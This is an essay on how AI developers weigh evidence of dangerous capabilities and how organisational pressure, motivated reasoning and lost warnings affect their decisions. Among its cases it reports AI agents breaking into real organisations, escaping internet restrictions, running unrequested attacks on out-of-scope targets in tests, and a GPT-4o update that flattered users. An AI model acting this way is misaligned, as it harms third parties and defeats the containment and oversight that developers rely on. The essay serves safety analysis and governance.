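Anthropic then announced on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The break-ins happened during incorrectly set up evaluations dating back to April, and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

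The companies then paused some of their work:

- **OpenAI, August:** the company announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks. This pause covered training aimed at deployment. *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.
- **Anthropic, August:** in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.
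- **OpenAI, September:** by 25 September the company had decided to pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Reports differ on what caused the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* links it to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

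Evaluations had shown for months that models were becoming good at cyberattacks, but OpenAI announced its training pauses only after the Hugging Face breach. In February, as a precaution, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber, a level that does not require a pause in training. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its cyber results for 2026 were above the trend of the previous two years.

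### Overreaction or new information?

The breaches may have caused an overreaction because they were more vivid than the test results. A company that already knew its models could find and exploit security holes should not have been very surprised when they did. If its leaders were much more worried about capability in July than in June, they were probably giving too much weight to the latest event.

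But the breaches also provided information that capability tests mostly don't. A capture-the-flag exercise can show that a model is able to break into a system testers have chosen, but not how often it will attack a system nobody told it to attack, or whether the company's containment, the measures that keep a model inside the test, will hold. The agents at Hugging Face provided evidence on both.

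A single breach can justify a large change of mind about containment. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its containment is unreliable. If unreliable containment has a 50% chance of leading to a breach in any six months, and reliable containment a 2% chance, a breach is 25 times as likely when containment is unreliable. After one breach, the company should raise its estimate from 10% to about 74%. A single flood should change a town's estimate of flood risk much less if the town has 50 years of flood records, because the company has little earlier evidence about how its newest models would behave in this situation.

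On the same numbers, the company's caution should fade slowly. If it changed nothing, two quiet months should lower its estimate only from 74% to 69%, and a quiet year should lower it to about 42%. A company that relaxed completely after two months without repairing anything would be behaving like Gallagher's homeowners, only much faster. If it had repaired its containment and tested the repairs, it could reasonably relax sooner. An observer can therefore learn little from the length of a pause without knowing what the company did during it.

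OpenAI's September promise makes resuming depend on new safeguards, which fits reasonable updating better than a fixed waiting period would. The choice of work to pause is also some evidence of reasonable updating. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after breaches during cyber evaluations, so it seems to have responded to what had gone wrong. OpenAI's September pause covered work with tools, which also matches the problem. The connection is less clear for its August pause in training aimed at deployment.

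The August pauses are also hard to interpret because OpenAI was responding to a worrying assessment as well as a breach. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Nobody outside the company can tell how long it would have paused for the assessment alone.

A fairer comparison would be between a breach and a test result that shows nearly the same behaviour. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute reported results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI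 model. A developer that judges evidence by what it shows should take such a result nearly as seriously as a real breach, allowing for the possibility that models behave differently in simulations. If it pauses only when a real company is the victim, it is probably reacting to how vivid the incident is.

Caution seems to have lasted into the autumn. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and Anthropic delayed a model in November. But internal tests had shown that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, so OpenAI had separate evidence for that decision. New incidents in September also kept the subject in people's minds.

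I think the breaches justified much of the August and September caution about containment, and that the companies had probably been too relaxed about it in the spring. Anthropic's earliest breach happened in April, and the company could in principle have discovered it then from its own systems. A stronger test will come after a long period without incidents. If a developer then drops the restrictions it introduced in 2026 without evidence that its containment has improved, the caution was probably a reaction to recent events.

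## Organisational pressure: deadlines, rivals and the cost of a positive finding

Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy. On the day Anthropic published it in February 2026, he wrote that he had seen "an enormous amount of pressure" at the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, and also pressure to describe its safeguards as on track to be strong enough. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself and wished it were not there.

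Anthropic's staff were under pressure because they knew, before they looked at the evidence, what a positive finding would lead to. Under the old policy, if a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for weapons or for automated research, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good. He also saw no plausible way to get the required protections ready in time without such a slowdown, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these capabilities within two years.

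Cost is a legitimate reason to hold back from a response. In the earlier cost-loss examples, a pause was worthwhile only above a 25% chance of danger, and a filter above 2%. At 17%, a company should add the filter and keep training. But the cost of a pause doesn't make the model any less likely to be dangerous. If staff who dread a pause talk themselves into an estimate of 1%, the company is still right not to pause, but it also fails to add the filter it needs. This mistake is more likely when a single finding triggers both responses, because nobody can then argue for the filter without also arguing for the pause.

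Karnofsky had a reason to stress the pressure, because it was one of his arguments for changing the policy, which he had been trying to do since February 2025. But it was also awkward to admit about his own employer. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite, including the incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, but they rely on the company's account and add no separate evidence. The testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, but much weaker evidence that it changed no decisions, because people are bad at noticing when their interests have affected their judgement.

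### Checking bad news for longer

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, often unknowingly, towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated a simple form of it in 1992, in experiments described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a paper strip that they believed tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, then watched to see if it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green watched it for much longer before they accepted the result.

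In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from pieces of information shown one at a time, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The information strongly suggested that the student was unintelligent. Participants who disliked the student soon stopped, but those who liked the student kept looking for more favourable information.

Participants in these experiments only decided when to stop looking for evidence, without inventing any, and evaluators have to make the same decision. If a score is alarming a week before launch, the team will probably look for a bug in the grading, ask whether the model had seen the questions in training, and run the test again, whereas a team with a reassuring score can just write it up. These checks are good practice, but skipping them when the score is reassuring creates a bias, because a bug can lower a score as well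 as raise it.

Kunda (1990) argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that seems reasonable. If so, clear evidence limits the bias. When a model fails every easy test, there is little to argue about, but the saturated tests and loosely worded survey for Claude Opus 4.6 left plenty of room for a reasonable-sounding case either way.

Some extra checking of bad news may be sensible. A person who feels healthy has reason to doubt a test strip that indicates a rare deficiency. Similarly, a developer that thinks only 5% of models are dangerous should find a dangerous-capability flag more surprising than a clean result. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict what they already believe, and judge them to be weaker. But people also give weak evidence too much credit when it supports the side they prefer,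 and suspicion of surprising results does not easily explain this.

Motivated reasoning may also be less common than people think. Researchers found no sign of it in some tests of political beliefs. But when they assigned people a side to argue, as jobs often do, the assignment affected beliefs more if people knew their side before they saw the information.

### Working for the seller

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how much conflicts of interest have compromised them. Three of these researchers later reported experiments on the problem.

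Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half were told they were working for the company whose accounts they were checking, and half for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

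The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the auditors had never met a client and did not have to justify their answers to one. They also had good reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

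The next experiment tested whether people believe their own side's case. The researchers put 112 people in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent advising each of them. The agents then gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw. The researchers told them to be as impartial as they could and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of a figure from a panel of professors, which was $14 million.

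The sellers' agents put the company's value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13 million, but their valuation was $4.2 million below the panel's.

Paying agents according to the sale price, or offering them the prospect of future business, made no significant difference to these private valuations, and agents on a fixed fee were biased too. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues again found that agents favoured their own side in private. They found no significant difference between agents who had got to know their clients and those who had never met them.

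If this carries over to AI, evaluators may still be biased even if they own no shares in the company. At Anthropic, the experts who assess the risks also draft the report that argues for continuing. Someone who has spent weeks making that argument may find it hard to judge it impartially.

The buyers' agents were about 30% below the panel. If an evaluator lowered a probability of danger by the same proportion, 17% would become 12%, which is still well above a 5% action point, but 7% would become 4.9%, which would change the decision. Pressure this strong would therefore matter mainly in close cases, which are common in the grey zone.

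The comparison is rough, since $3 is a small reward for accuracy and the agents had no professional duty to be impartial. Many evaluators also took the job because they worry about AI, and may feel that they are there to serve the public rather than to help the launch.

### When every test must agree

Repeating only the tests that flag a model can cause a developer to miss many dangerous models, even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a developer accepts any clean result immediately but repeats the test after a flag, and responds only if every test flags the model. Each test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, and the results are independent. Requiring two flags catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of dangerous models, and requiring three catches only 51%. The share of safe models that trigger a response also falls, from 20% with one test to 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

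The table applies these rules to the 1,000 models in the earlier example, of which 50 are dangerous. It counts a response as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20. The last row is for a developer that tests every model three times and responds if at least two tests flag it.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 20% | 430 |
| Two tests, both must flag | 64% | 4% | 430 |
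| Three tests, all must flag | 51% | 0.8% | 521 |
| Three tests on every model, majority decides | 90% | 10% | 248 |

The second round does no harm here, because a flag followed by a clean result brings the probability of danger back to 5%. This is the action point, where the harm from the extra misses exactly equals the benefit of the avoided responses. The rule goes wrong in the third round, when the developer releases a model with two flags and one clean result despite a 17% chance that it is dangerous.

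Retesting is sound when one flag isn't enough to justify a response. If only 1% of models are dangerous, one flag leaves the probability of danger below the action point, but a second raises it to about 14%. Retesting also makes sense when the second test is much better than the first, as a laboratory study might be, or when someone has found a specific fault in the first. In each case, the developer should combine the new result with the old one. A developer that treats any clean result as cancelling all earlier flags will eventually clear almost any model if it keeps testing.

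Real tests are rarely independent. A developer that asks a model the same questions again will often get the same answers, so retesting will remove fewer true flags than the table shows, but also fewer false ones. The calculation also assumes that testing is free, but the majority rule requires more than twice as many tests as the rule that all three tests must flag. Still, the direction of the error doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its Opus 4.6 survey had the same weakness.

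Small biases can also add up when a developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case arguing that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold, so a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

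Suppose the evidence supports only 97% confidence in each of the seven components. The overall confidence is then 0.97^7, or about 81%. A team under pressure could raise this to 95% by increasing each figure by just over two percentage points, and a reviewer would probably not notice any single change. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the components were independent, and they note that an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better.

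### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Evaluators can keep checking only until a decision is due. The best-known evidence on whether deadlines worsen such decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it is disputed.

In 2008 the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the schedule had helped cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved shortly before their deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs given more time.

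The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If he was right, there were few other drugs to compare them with, and those may have been unusual.

Carpenter admitted some of the errors but said the FDA's own records also had errors, and he kept his conclusion. In his new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later turned out to have severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

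The argument continued after Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the follow-up contained several clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other differences between the drugs that might explain the result.

The FDA data are weak evidence that deadlines distort decisions, because even clean data would fit two explanations. Reviewers in a hurry may approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned. Drugs with complicated evidence may also take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, even if the reviewers judge them as well as they can.

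Deadlines can affect AI test results more directly, because testers with less time can do less elicitation, which usually lowers scores. If testers had only two days to test the imagined model from the first section, they might have stopped at its plain-run score of 58, below the warning line. An unfinished test should still lead to a response under a rule-out standard, but under a rule-in standard it leads to an ordinary release.

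### Testing before a launch

Most of what outsiders know about rushed testing at AI companies comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. It also reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

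The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, also said publicly that it had relatively little time for testing.

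These reports are good evidence that testing time shrank, and METR's statement is particularly useful because it came from a named tester. They are weaker evidence that decisions got worse, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a company that has planned a launch party can still cancel the launch. But automation helps least with slow work, such as probing by experts or testing whether novices succeed in a laboratory. Harder questions can take many weeks to answer, and METR needed eleven for its 2026 assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

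Companies can move their launch dates, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so an AI deadline is less rigid than an FDA one. However, the people who can move the date will also have to explain the delay to customers and investors.

Karnofsky wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity. This makes pausing a greater disadvantage, which a company can properly consider in its decision, but it also gives staff a reason to argue that their own model adds little danger. Anthropic's old policy had an escape clause that would have let the company lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that relying on this clause would have created an incentive to call the extra risk small "even when it wasn't".

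Money the company has already spent may add to the pressure. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played an executive deciding how much more research money to give a company division that had already received some. They gave the most when the division had performed badly after the first funding and they had chosen it over another division themselves.

If AI companies behave the same way, the executive who approved an expensive training run is more likely to be biased than the evaluator who sees the model only once it is finished. But the comparison is imperfect, because Staw's students learned that their investment was failing, while a dangerous-capability finding often means that training worked very well. An executive who releases the model anyway may simply want to profit from its success.

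### Pressure towards caution

Public commitments can also give companies a reason to respond when they might prefer not to. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated partly because the company had publicly declared the goal. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report.

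So the same policy that tempted staff to deny one danger also made them work harder against another. Karnofsky's explanation is that the filters were ambitious but achievable, whereas nobody could see how to meet the requirements for the higher thresholds. If he is right, demanding requirements are most likely to distort a finding when staff see no way to meet them.

Williams and Freund argue that a public promise to pause made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, because doing so would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps action from regulators. They also note that safety frameworks have served as a basis for laws such as California's SB-53, so breaking a framework may now carry legal risk. Fear of liability might lead a company to add safeguards, but it might also lead its lawyers to prefer that nobody record a figure such as 17%.

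Moore and colleagues doubt that legal penalties do much to reduce unconscious bias. People can't correct a bias they don't know they have, and a distant, unlikely punishment influences them less than a client they deal with every day. AI evaluators are in a similar position because they work in the same building as colleagues who are waiting for the launch, while the people who might be harmed are strangers.

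Staff can push back too, and a company that depends on a few hundred sought-after researchers has to take their objections seriously. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its policy, and it shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance. Employees can also resign publicly. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

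Some pressures favour exaggerating the danger. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capabilities. In the role experiments, the buyers' agents and the sellers' agents were both biased, so people whose job is to find dangers may come to see too many. An evaluation team could lean towards alarm while the executives above it lean towards release. These biases need not cancel out, because the executives make the final decision.

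Reputational pressure also applies mainly to what outsiders can see. A company that keeps training after its models break into another firm's computers has to defend that choice in public, but it may never have to defend its staff quietly settling on 4% instead of 7%. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of this sort of policy. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks and followed breaches the public already knew about.

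## How warnings get lost between testers and decision-makers

An evaluator who resists pressure to play down a danger can still fail to warn anyone who can act on it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, findings pass through other people before they reach the leaders who decide, and doubts can get lost at any step. A tester may keep quiet because nobody else looks worried, or a manager may pass on a report's conclusion without saying how uncertain it was. Senior people may demand proof before looking further, or mistake silence in a meeting for agreement.

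### Smoke in the room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let in white smoke through a vent. The smoke thickened until it filled the room, according to an online psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it 10% of the time.

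Groups of three reported the smoke 38% of the time. If each person had behaved like the students who were alone, 75% of whom reported it, at least one person in the group would have done so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). We would expect the 38% rate if each person's chance of reporting the smoke had fallen to about 15%.

This matters to a committee that treats silence as evidence. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 17% chance that a model is dangerous, and it asks three testers in a meeting whether they have any concerns. Nobody speaks. Assume for simplicity that testers never object to a safe model. If each tester independently has a 75% chance of speaking up about a dangerous model, their silence should lower the committee's estimate to 0.3%. But if they behave like the groups in the smoky room, and all stay silent about five in eight dangerous models, the estimate should fall only to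 11%, which is still well above the 5% action point.

Latané and Darley suggested that people who stay silent may see their calm neighbours and conclude that nothing is wrong, or may suspect a fire but not want to look frightened. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* adds diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act. The first two explanations depend on the danger being ambiguous. The smoke might have been steam, and a high score on a saturated test might mean very little. If everyone hides their doubts while checking how the others react, each person will see only calm people.

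The experiment had only eight groups, so it can't measure the size of the effect very precisely. Yudkowsky wrote in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that he had read several replications and variations with a "blatant" effect. He didn't expect the finding to fail to replicate, though he thought every result in the field now needed a question mark. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of videos of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of the conflicts, and someone was most likely to help when the most people were present. But anyone watching a fight can see that something is wrong, so this study doesn't show that groups respond well to signs that could have an innocent explanation.

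### The fire-alarm debate

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used the smoke experiment to explain what fire alarms do. He argued that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People leave anyway because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will look foolish. He thought there would never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). Each advance would be more like smoke under the door, which a respectable expert could always explain away.

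Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that such systems were very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's confidence was not based on a worked-out view of future progress. A company might expose hidden doubts in the same way, by asking its evaluators to make specific predictions rather than asking whether they are comfortable with a launch.

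Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even real fire alarms don't reliably work like this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a ringing alarm added, people sitting with calm actors still stayed in the room. She thinks people usually respond to a risk gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. There was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about the ozone hole or climate change. She thinks the fear of looking frightened slows a society's response but doesn't prevent it.

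Grace may well be right about societies, but a discussion that gradually moves in the right direction could still be too slow for a company that is launching a model within days. Grace also suggests that an alarm gives cautious people something objective to point to, so they don't have to defend their own judgement. A capability threshold can do this for testers, who can report that a score has passed it without admitting they are scared. The threshold helps much less once the tests are saturated and the decision rests on opinion.

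### Columbia

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. During the flight, NASA staff and contractors had asked three times for pictures of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced these requests through emails, logs and transcripts.

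Engineers who reviewed the launch film noticed the strike the next day. None of the cameras had a clear view of the impact, so the head of their group asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting images of Columbia in orbit. The other two requests came on 21 January from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers assessing how bad the damage might be. One went through a contractor's manager. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, sent the other to a manager in his own engineering department.

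Hale asked the military to start planning on the morning of 22 January, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. The managers all said no.

Those engineers thought NASA had turned down their own request, although the cancellation was partly a response to Hale's. A contractor's manager had said that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked the engineers what this meant, most shrugged. They needed the images to find out how serious the damage was, but they could get them only by first showing that it was serious. Thiokol's engineers had faced much the same demand the night before Challenger's launch.

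Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioning the posters around NASA that urged staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. The next day, a colleague from mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department. He declined because he thought the managers would have to agree and wouldn't without definitive data. He later told reporters that he regretted not speaking up, according to CBS News.

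#### What the managers heard

The engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which NASA's contractors had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's protective tiles, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the program had overestimated damage in tests with small debris.

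The engineers presented their findings at 7 am on 24 January. They stressed how uncertain they were, but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. An hour later Don McCormack, who had received the briefing, summarised it aloud for Ham's team without the engineers' charts. Another official had already told the meeting that the crew knew there were "no concerns".

McCormack mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris and where it had hit. He said he saw no safety issue "here yet in anything that we've looked at". Ham restated this without McCormack's caveats as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". The Board found that nobody asked a technical question or sought minority views from the engineers.

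The managers had doubts of their own. Three days earlier, Ham had written in an email that the official reason for continuing to fly after a previous loss of foam "was lousy then and still is". The Board thought she was mainly worried about the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if that reason failed. It also found that the key managers understood foam could destroy a shuttle. Like the students in the smoky room, both managers and engineers had worries they didn't voice when they were together.

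Ham has defended her decisions. According to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), she said she never received a formal request for images and nobody raised the subject in her team's meetings. This is compatible with the engineers' account, since their requests went through other people. Ham also believed the crew could do nothing about any damage. The Board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators it was unclear whether even the best spy satellites would have detected the damage, according to CBS News.

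The Board found no evidence that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out how good the images would be or how much trouble they would cause. NASA lost nothing by cancelling the images if they could not have helped, but asking would have taken little effort. By the cost-loss rule, a small chance of danger justifies an easy check, so the engineers should not have needed anything like proof.

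### Safety climate

NASA put up posters urging staff to speak up, but it also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to a space-station launch date in February 2004. Madsen, whose work on NASA's unmanned missions came up earlier, says employees are very good at picking up what their managers really value.

He and his colleagues examined anomalies from 1989 to 2010. They linked a poor safety climate to fewer reports, and found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency. NASA also recognised more when leaders emphasised the project's importance, which is a little surprising because delaying a more important project has worse consequences. Columbia flew during a period of low reporting, according to BYU News.

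The study was observational, so it can't show that the leaders' emphasis caused the extra reports. A serious accident, for example, could lead managers to talk more about safety and engineers to look harder for problems. Still, the study is a good reason not to be reassured when staff at a hurried AI company raise few concerns.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a warning about a model update reached decision-makers at OpenAI, who went ahead with the update anyway. The warning concerned a fault in the model's behaviour, not a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

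Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, completed the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It has since called the launch "the wrong call".

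The users' approval was weak evidence against the testers' worry, since users might well have liked the update more because it was sycophantic. OpenAI had started to train the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial.

This is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common during development and that diagnosing them can be very hard. OpenAI also had hundreds of other signals to consider. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, however, counts the testers' remarks among the signs that OpenAI released the update too early. To settle this, we would need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, because if they felt that way about half of them, their warning was weak evidence of a problem.

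The update was also fairly easy to undo, since the full rollback took about a day. This limits the loss from a bad launch and makes it more reasonable to go ahead despite a vague doubt. The same doubt should count for much more if the model might help someone build a weapon, because withdrawing the model would not take back what that person had learned.

A week after the rollout, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These promises will be properly tested when a launch is due and a tester is uneasy even though all the numbers look good.

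### Ways around the chain of command

Companies can also let staff bypass their managers, as Anthropic does with its anonymous reporting channel. California's SB-53 requires large AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and to share those reports with the company's directors at least quarterly.

There is little public evidence on how much AI company staff use channels for reporting concerns. Even a count of reports would be hard to interpret, because a year with none could mean that nobody was worried or that nobody dared to say so.

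The Columbia case suggests that staff may not use another route even when offered one. Rocha thought he should defer to his managers and that he lacked the data to change their minds. He did not tell investigators that he feared punishment, and legal protection against retaliation would not have addressed his deference or his lack of data. Going around the official route didn't work for his colleagues. NASA cancelled Hale's request, and one of its liaison officers then asked the military to make sure that future requests came through the proper channels.

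A channel for reporting violations would also have been little help to the GPT-4o testers, because nobody had broken a rule and they had only a feeling that something was off. Direct access to the board has a similar weakness, since a tester who thinks there is an 11% chance of danger may not feel entitled to a director's time.

Kroll and colleagues propose making it somebody's job to object, with senior roles for safety staff and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. This might reduce the fear of looking foolish, because nobody is surprised when the official critic objects. But they argue from past disasters and don't measure whether such roles work. NASA already had a senior safety official in 2003. When he heard about the possible request for images, he left the decision to the shuttle's managers. The Board concluded that safety staff who did not speak up could not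 provide the "checks and balances" they were there for.

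## What AI companies did when a threshold came near

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic several times held something back because a model seemed close to a dangerous capability or behaved dangerously. In one case, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Seventeen months earlier, the company had launched a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' unease. The companies' published policies required only some of the decisions to hold back, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise that would have required the most.

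### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4. Although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, its standard at the time required a response if it could not rule this out.

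Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model's weights (its learned numbers), because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

No delay to the launch is publicly known. Much of the visible burden came from running the protections afterwards. Engineers had to keep the classifiers fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should get exemptions. Companies that sell Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky, who credits the policy with making these protections possible, is unsure whether they were worth the effort.

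Reasoned judgement explains this decision well. An unnecessary filter would do far less harm than a biological attack, so even a low probability of danger justified acting, and Anthropic acted without waiting for proof. It did so despite years of uneventful releases, which is evidence against complacency, and no recent disaster had alarmed it.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Greenblatt pointed out the change at the time. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard covered, and that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic still relaxed a requirement just before it applied. An unrealistic requirement gives a company a good reason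 to change it but also puts staff under pressure to do so, and outsiders cannot easily tell which led to the change.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

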